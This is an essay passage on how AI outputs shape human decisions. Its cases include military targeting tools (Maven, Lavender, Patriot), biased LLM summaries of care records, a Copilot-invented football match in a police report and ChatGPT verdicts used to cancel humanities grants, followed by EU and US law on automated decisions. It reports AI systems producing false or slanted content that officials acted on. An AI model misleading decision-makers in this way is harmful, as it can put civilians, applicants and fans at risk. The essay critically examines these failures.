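When software proposes a target, a person usually keeps the formal authority to approve it. Tools that only propose targets therefore fall outside the definition used in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which covers systems that identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Those talks ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (Banner and Backbone, 2026).

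Software can influence an attack from the first step. In 2017, the US military began using algorithms from the Pentagon's Project Maven to find objects in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, describes their use near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. During a raid on the leader of Islamic State, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

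The software correctly detected the vehicle. The commander judged separately whether the men inside were a threat, but he would not have had to make that judgement if the software had missed the vehicle too.

### Patriot crews in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen.

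According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's flight matched them. The crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what seemed to be a missile heading for them. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they knew little about other aircraft in the area. Their training had also focused more on recognising generic threats than on false alarms.

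The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With those numbers, trusting an alarm is riskier than it sounds. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. If every flight passed a battery, the crews would get about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so almost a third of the alarms would be false.

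The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. More control would have done little to help the crew that fired on the Tornado, who had a minute to act and no independent picture of the sky. They needed better identification equipment and a working link to other units before the alarm sounded.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

A Patriot crew has to decide quickly because a real missile would arrive within moments, but people reviewing a target list face that kind of deadline only if their commanders set one.

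In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a program that rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army had allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists after a manual check of several hundred names suggested it was right about 90% of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

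One person spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would need about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 20 minutes each, the job would take around six years. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking each person's sex could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who had bought a phone that once belonged to a fighter.

The 90% figure also depends on who counts as a militant. The officers said that the army sometimes used a broader definition, and that the program then also flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Broadening the definition adds people to a target list even though no one has learned anything new about them.

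The Israeli army denied this account in a statement published by The Guardian. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal criteria.

The two sides disagree about whether the program predicted anything, and outsiders can't settle that without access to it. Both may be right about the reviews, because an army's rules can require an independent examination even when an officer with dozens of names a day spends 20 seconds on each. Records of which files analysts opened, and for how long, would show how often they followed the rule.

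### Maven in the Iran war

By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had grown from an experiment with drone footage into software central to US operations. Google had left the project in 2018 after protests about its role, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, had replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from more than 150 sources, and commanders use it to view and coordinate operations and to choose targets.

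The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), written by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes Maven as identifying and prioritising targets. Anthropic's language model Claude added a "reasoning layer" within it. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said AI had helped cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds. Officials involved in a Pentagon investigation told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

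Some of the gains had little to do with choosing targets. An Air Force general said AI had cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made American crews safer.

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, but that pace doesn't reveal how long anyone spent reviewing each target. If a single commander had to approve all 1,000 targets on the first day, he would have had at most 86 seconds for each, even without sleep. If 20 people were on duty around the clock and divided the targets among them, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Staff may also have prepared many of the targets weeks or years earlier.

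The officials gave the Los Angeles Times better evidence of haste. They said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets, but they gave no figure for the time per target.

Preparing a target years in advance leaves plenty of time to review it, but the information can go out of date, so someone has to check it again before the strike.

### The school in Minab

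On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 and that there has been no final count.

The building had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that a wall separated it from the compound by 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. At least one American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that wasn't connected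 to the main targeting database.

That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026. According to the officials, the site was fed into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. They said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If staff skipped a check because no warning appeared, they made an omission error like those of the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

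Palantir told the newspaper that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account of the officials' claims inaccurate, according to Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk* (2026). But after the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed, a person familiar with the work said.

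Maven's role in causing the strike is not established. The claim that staff relied on it too much comes from unnamed officials describing an investigation that the Pentagon hasn't released. Even by their account, the mistake began with an old record that people had failed to correct. Analysts drafting a list by hand from the same database could have included the same building, though the slower process would have given them more chances to look at a recent image. No public evidence shows how highly Maven ranked the school, what its screen displayed, or whether anyone opened a satellite image before approving the strike.

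The officials also blamed cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review had become routine, though not mandatory, and would have included mapping civilians in the area. The officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake.

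The most detailed published findings come from a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council. On 17 September 2026, it concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. The experts found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the compound next door. They said the failure to verify the target was reckless rather than merely negligent, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

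The mission's account of the intelligence differs from the officials'. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately. Both accounts could be true, but the intelligence described in each would need a different check. A new satellite image could show a playground, but finding out whether a particular man is inside a building takes other sources.

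The mission's report is not legally binding, and the US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Hegseth had announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Centcom, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). By September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released it and said the incident was still under investigation. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although a preliminary military finding, first reported in March, was that US forces had probably carried out the strike using outdated data.

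### More strikes in Somalia

A single strike can't show whether target-finding software makes war more or less dangerous for civilians. Shabibi's Airwars study looks at a longer period in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven at an airbase in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), an article summarising the study, gives its figures for the two years before and after Maven arrived:

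| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. About two-thirds of the increase in deaths therefore comes from the larger number of strikes, and the rest from more deaths per strike.

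This comparison can't show that Maven caused either change, as the study acknowledges. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths, even without new software.

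In Kentucky, Albright could use the high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as a comparison group. Airwars has no such group, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. With that information, researchers could compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. They would still have to consider whether commanders used the software for the harder cases.

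The death counts are also disputed. Airwars gives minimum figures for civilians reported killed in alleged US strikes. The Intercept (2020) reported that the US military's Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids, although the command's internal documents listed seven reports of civilian harm in the first half of 2019 alone. Some of the increase could come from observers getting better at recording deaths after 2017, but the true increase could be larger if they missed more deaths as strikes multiplied.

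The study weakens the claim that AI targeting protects civilians, because it found no evidence of reduced harm. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites through the study, reports that the software's first models were less than 30% accurate at detecting objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on drone footage from there.

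More precise targeting software could still lead to more civilian deaths if commanders use it to attack more often. Suppose 100 strikes kill 40 civilians. If a new tool halves the deaths per strike but helps commanders find and strike three times as many targets, 300 strikes will kill 60. The manufacturer could truthfully call the tool more precise even though civilian deaths had risen by half.

### The moral crumple zone

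In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined who gets blamed when automated systems fail. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses it for cases where the person nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame even though a control room indicator had misled them about a stuck valve.

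The idea applies only if the last person in the chain had little control over the outcome and others blame her as though she had a great deal, so a mistake alone is not enough.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado meets the first condition, since they had a minute to decide, their software was misleading and a communications link was missing. But the official reviews did not make the crew a crumple zone, because they considered more than who had fired. The British summary also cited the classification criteria, the crew's training and the identification equipment, and the American board recommended redesigning the software and displays.

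Under the working conditions the officers described, a Lavender reviewer also had little control. The army says analysts must verify every target, which makes him formally responsible. If the army then blamed him for a strike on the wrong man, without asking who had set the number of names he had to review, Elish's description would fit well. He would still be partly to blame, because someone who checks only a target's sex knows he hasn't established whether the man is a fighter.

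Minab fits the idea less well, because no individual has publicly taken the blame. The officials described small failures by many people that added up, and at least one analyst had noticed the changes at the site years earlier. Palantir says the data was not its responsibility, while the Pentagon won't comment on an unfinished investigation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. On that view, a state can be responsible for the strike regardless of what its software did.

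The public can also blame software for what people did. If it concludes that AI chose the school, it may pay less attention to who demanded 1,000 targets in a day, who cut the civilian-protection teams and who left the old record in the database. Blaming a single careless analyst would have the same effect.

The Pentagon's law of war manual states that the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons", but this doesn't establish which person in a long chain failed to meet those obligations. Investigators could establish that by publishing the history of the Minab file: who entered and changed the record, who opened it in the last days of February, which images they saw, and who approved the strike.

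## What changes when a machine writes the summary an official reads?

In ordinary paperwork, as in the Minab strike, it can be hard to tell whether anyone opened the original source. An official who receives a language model's summary of a long file may decide without reading the rest. Even if the summary recommends nothing, it can steer her decision by omitting a fact, putting another one first, changing the tone or including something false.

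When the caseworker in the home-care example sees a risk score of 34, she knows that a program estimated it and could be wrong, but the half page of notes looks like the file itself. She also has no way to override a summary. If the program had made no recommendation, and she had chosen three visits a week because she never learned about the fall in March, every record would show that she had used her own judgement.

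A language model may omit different things from each file it summarizes. Fixed forms, like the one US disability examiners fill in, also leave things out of the record, but the gaps are the same for every claimant, so a lawyer can learn where they are.

### Two accurate summaries of one file

Suppose the man's sixty pages contain 40 facts that matter for his care, and the city wants a summary of six. Here are two that a model could write:

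| First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|
| He cannot dress himself. | He needs help with dressing. |
| He fell in March and lay on the floor for two hours. | He washes and eats without help. |
| He missed his heart tablets four times last month. | He walks to the shop most mornings. |
| He has lost six kilos since the winter. | His balance improved after physiotherapy. |
| He has left the gas on twice. | His daughter lives ten minutes away. |
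| His wife, who used to help him, died last year. | He told the nurse that he was managing. |

Every line in both summaries is true. A caseworker who reads the first would probably grant daily visits, while one who reads the second might think three a week generous. The summaries share only one fact, that he needs help with dressing, and it sounds less serious in the second.

A supervisor who checked each sentence against the file would find no errors in either summary. She would have to read the whole file to notice that the second one omits the fall, and the summary was meant to save her that work.

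A model can choose six facts from 40 in 3,838,380 ways, even before it decides on their order or wording. If it picked them at random, 15% of summaries would mention the fall. A good model will do much better, but the right choice depends on the decision the reader is making. A caseworker needs to know about the fall, while a pharmacist checking his prescriptions may need the full list of tablets.

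### Men and women in English care notes

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether models summarise the same facts differently for men and women. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people in one London borough and made a second version of each, changing only the person's sex, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Since the facts were identical, a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

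Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women alike on every measure, but Google's Gemma did not.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a difference in how the summaries began. Gemma often opened a woman's summary by saying that the text described her care needs, but opened a man's by describing the man himself. One summary said that a man in hospital after a fall had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The version about a woman with the same history mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

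To check whether the models had invented the extra illnesses, Rickman searched all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms. He found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term that wasn't in the original. Gemma had mostly left out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men.

Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone. Councils allocate care according to need, so a more negative summary could get a man more help.

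The average difference was small. Across the 3,702 summaries Gemma wrote for each sex, the men's contained about one extra physical-health term for every five or six summaries. An omission can still matter to an individual woman, for example if her summary leaves out a chest infection. But no caseworker used these summaries to make a decision, so the study can't show that any woman would have received less care. Social workers also meet applicants in person, although Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect a visit to correct the first impression entirely.

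People can misreport a source too. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a later commentary, describes Gemma as recasting women's cognitive decline and fracture risk as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Rickman's counts don't fit that description, because Gemma used more mental-health terms for men. BART, a model from 2019, was the one that used "emotional" more often for women.

### Do summaries change what readers choose?

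In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of summaries by giving some readers a model's summary of a product review and others the original. The products included headsets and radios. According to *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users*, a UC San Diego article about the research, 70 people took part. Those who read a summary said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original review.

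That is a gap of 32 percentage points, but it doesn't apply to a typical summary, because the researchers picked examples in which the model had drastically changed the tone. The models changed the tone of the source in 26.42% of cases, and most of those changes seem to have been milder. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives a breakdown for 1,000 product reviews and four models. Depending on the model, 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. A change from positive to neutral was more common.

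Suppose that 2 of every 100 summaries reverse the tone and shift readers' choices by 32 points, and the other 98 have no effect. The average shift would be about 0.6 points. An agency that looked only at its overall approval rate would probably never notice. But if it summarised 50,000 files a year, 1,000 of the summaries would have a misleading tone.

In about 10% of cases, the models also drew more heavily on the beginning of a text than on later parts. If a medical file lists the oldest entries first, the summary could give more weight to an old diagnosis than to a recent fall.

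In the same research, the models also gave false answers to 60.33% of questions about news from after their training. This was a test of fact-checking in which they had no article to consult, so the result doesn't mean that 60% of summaries contain invented details.

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing these problems, such as instructing the model to cover the whole text or summarising the beginning, middle and end separately. Some worked for particular models and tasks, but none worked for all of them, and some made the models less reliable in other ways.

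### When advice comes with written reasons

A model can also write a rationale, which presents selected facts as reasons for a recommendation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such rationales with MIT Solve, a programme that supports early-stage innovations. They asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 proposals should go forward. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

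Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely than those working alone to decide as the AI recommended, particularly when it recommended rejection. Written rationales increased their reliance further. Screeners tended to follow rationales that were persuasive and consistent across criteria.

An earlier conference paper on the experiment, by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), also reports that rationales influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise. This makes sense, because a screener can check whether an application is complete but not whether an idea is promising, so a well-argued rationale may persuade her when she is unsure.

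Both groups with AI performed better than the people working alone, so greater reliance was not simply a loss. The result is a problem mainly for agencies that add explanations hoping to make staff more critical. An explanation can help a reader find a mistake if it points to something she can check, such as a missing budget, but one that only sounds coherent gives her another reason to agree. A military lawyer who reads a software-drafted case for attacking a target faces the same difficulty, with far less room for error.

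### What would the official have read instead?

The case for summaries is strongest when nobody has time to read the full record. Rickman notes that care records can span decades, and that people have suffered avoidable harm because staff didn't know about important details in them. He also cites research in which models summarised health records better than people did.

A fair test should compare the summary with whatever the official would otherwise have read. If the caseworker has two minutes and reads two of the sixty pages at random, she has a one-in-thirty chance of reaching the page that mentions the fall. A summary that includes it only half the time would make her 15 times as likely to learn about it. If she would otherwise have read all sixty pages, the same summary would halve her chance of learning about it.

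The financial benefits are less certain than official announcements suggest. The British government's spring 2024 budget projected that using language models in healthcare would bring annual productivity gains of £500 million to £850 million. To measure the actual saving, an agency would have to subtract the time staff spend checking summaries and correcting decisions based on bad ones from the reading time saved.

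The error rates above don't describe the systems an agency could buy in late 2026. Rickman tested models from 2019 and 2024 on texts of 200 to 500 words. The San Diego research included several small models and GPT-3.5, which was already old. Newer and larger models may omit much less, but they also get much longer files to summarise. The difference between Llama 3 and Gemma, both released in 2024, is a reason not to assume that a recent model is fair. Rickman has published his code, so an agency could run the same comparison on its own records before choosing a model.

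### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv learned that they could not attend a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban to a safety advisory group, which advises the city council on sports grounds. The force later gave the group a written report stating that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham in November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match.

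Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated at the Home Secretary's request. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that an interviewee from the force traced the false match to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told both Cooke and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI. According to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), he had blamed a Google search before admitting in a letter to MPs that the error came from Copilot. Nothing about the sentence showed where it had come from once somebody had pasted it into a police report.

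The safety group advised excluding the fans on 16 October after an oral briefing that didn't mention the false match, so that error did not cause the original ban. The written report was for an additional meeting on 24 October, but its accuracy still mattered because the group's chair had said the group would use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

Cooke found other inaccuracies in the report, most of them about disorder when Maccabi had played Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024:

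| Police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed | Dutch police said 1,200, and that the figure of 5,000 was for a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

These errors probably mattered more than the invented match. Anyone with a list of fixtures could have found that the match never took place, and it was little evidence of whether the fans were dangerous. The claims about Amsterdam exaggerated or reversed real events, which made the fans seem more violent and the mistakes harder to notice.

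The public does not know which of these claims came from software. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) says that confidential evidence traces some of the key claims about Amsterdam to a Copilot query, and that senior officers later repeated the false information to the safety group and to MPs. The query may have helped persuade officers to recommend the ban if they ran it before 16 October, but a later query could only have helped them defend that recommendation.

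The force had better sources, since its officers had spoken to the Dutch police and reviewed official Dutch reports, including ones that recorded who had ended up in the canal. But the officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the written report, and some of its contents never went through the force's intelligence unit. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly checked the material. He also found confirmation bias, meaning that officers gave too much weight to evidence that fitted their existing view of the fans. Copilot could supply material that supported that view, but it could affect the report only if officers accepted it without checking.

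The safety group had the formal authority to give different advice, but its members had "little or no option" but to accept a ban because the police made their case so forcefully, Cooke wrote. He found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation. In January 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) began investigating whether any officer or staff member had a case to answer for misconduct.

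### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025, the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers and institutions, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful. Her opinion, McMahon (2026), *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes in unusual detail how the government chose which grants to cancel.

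President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or not applicable, based on how closely it related to those subjects. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging humanities projects.

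Fox used ChatGPT to look for reasons to cancel grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave it short descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. There were 1,162 descriptions, according to a list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs.

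The words "at all" made it easy to answer yes, and Fox never told ChatGPT what he meant by DEI. The answer was yes for a project on recovering ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that they offered insight into Jewish thought. It was also yes for a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs and for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. The explanation for the plastics project described the industry's lobbying and ended with "#DEI".

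ChatGPT misled without inventing a project or misstating its subject. The ancient writings do concern Jewish thought, but the conclusion was misleading, and Fox's question had removed most of what a reader would need to dispute it. The NEH had already reduced each application to a description, which ChatGPT then shortened to a verdict and a few words.

Reading all 1,162 answers at 250 words a minute would take about an hour and a half, while spending 20 minutes on each application would take 387 hours. Fox and Cavanaugh did not open the applications or visit the projects' websites. Cavanaugh testified that he considered the spreadsheet's descriptions thorough.

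The NEH's chair had formal authority over grants. He signed the cancellation notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. Chairs had long relied on others to read applications, and had accepted the advisory council's recommendations more than 90% of the time, but the council made those recommendations after expert panels and staff had assessed the applications. In 2025, the people who selected grants for cancellation had not read the applications either. Judge McMahon found that DOGE officials, who had no legal authority over the grants, had exercised decisive control over which ones to end.

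The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and cut spending. It also argued that if anyone had classified projects by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. She permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations.

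It is harder to say how many grants were cancelled because of ChatGPT's answers. Fox testified that he used it to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI. Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, said the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". On the day they first met the agency's leaders, Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with money the government could presumably claw back. If officials already meant to cancel nearly all of those, ChatGPT changed few outcomes and mainly supplied reasons. But a one-line answer from ChatGPT may have cost some scholars a year's income if officials would otherwise have spared the grants that staff had rated "not applicable".

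## When does the law treat advice as a decision?

The US government argued that ChatGPT had classified the cancelled humanities grants, but Judge McMahon held the government responsible. Many other laws treat a decision differently depending on whether software or a person made it. In the European Union, a loan applicant refused by software can demand an explanation, put their case to a person and contest the result. They may lose those rights if a bank employee made the decision on the software's advice, even if the employee simply agreed with it.

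Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations that offer safeguards can still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put an employee at the end of the process, whether or not she contributes to the decision.

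### The SCHUFA case

The leading case on this question is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to erase data she said was wrong.

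SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to an administrative court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

If SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, nobody owed OQ a full explanation. The lender had made the decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

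Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met, and the court found that all three were:

- There must be a decision. The court held that this word is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
- The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.
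- It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court refers to a score that plays "a determining role". These phrases may not mean the same thing, since a bank could draw strongly on a score and still let a high salary outweigh it. The court didn't specify how strong the reliance has to be.

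Under the ruling, the decision happens when the agency calculates the score, before anyone at the bank opens the file. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the result therefore depends on a factual finding about how lenders usually respond to low scores. The same score could be a decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but only information at a bank that often lends to them anyway. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that the rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person at the bank really decides, but do apply if her involvement is only apparent.

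"Almost all cases" is a rate of agreement and, like Spain's 95%, doesn't show how many decisions the score changed. The court did not require proof of what the banks would have decided without the score. That makes the test easier to apply, but the test can then cover a score that changes few decisions.

The court described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The German court doubted that German law provided an exception, because that law regulated how companies use a score, not how an agency creates it.

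### What does the person have a right to know?

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on what an organisation must explain once a decision counts as automated. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

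An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. He also wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could compare them with her own.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an understandable explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. Telling someone how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

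An agency might tell an applicant, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her present address for three years instead of one. She could check and dispute that explanation. But it could distract her from a factor that counted for more, such as her neighbourhood. The ruling limits this risk by requiring that she can also understand which of her personal data the agency used.

A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret, and the court held that such a blanket rule was incompatible with the GDPR.

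### Rules about what the person does

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's approach after leaving the EU but changed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this has to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act also loosened the restrictions, so organisations may generally make automated decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

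California has a more detailed test in privacy regulations that apply from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

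The rules don't apply if the reviewer meets all three requirements. Otherwise, the business must notify people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review a claim individually and exercise independent medical judgement before a health insurer denies it as not medically necessary. The director may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, whether software or a colleague. The law may not help patients in Medicare Advantage plans, such as those in the nH Predict lawsuit, because federal law pre-empts many state rules for these plans.

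Courts have also set limits where no statute did. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It said judges may consider such scores but may not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and reports containing the scores must warn about their limitations.

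The Wisconsin court thought it mattered that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records the tool used. Under C-203/22, that would not be enough if the decision counted as automated, because the person must also learn how the data led to the result. But a sentencing judge would usually argue that she made the decision herself, so the European right might not apply.

### Rules about what the software does

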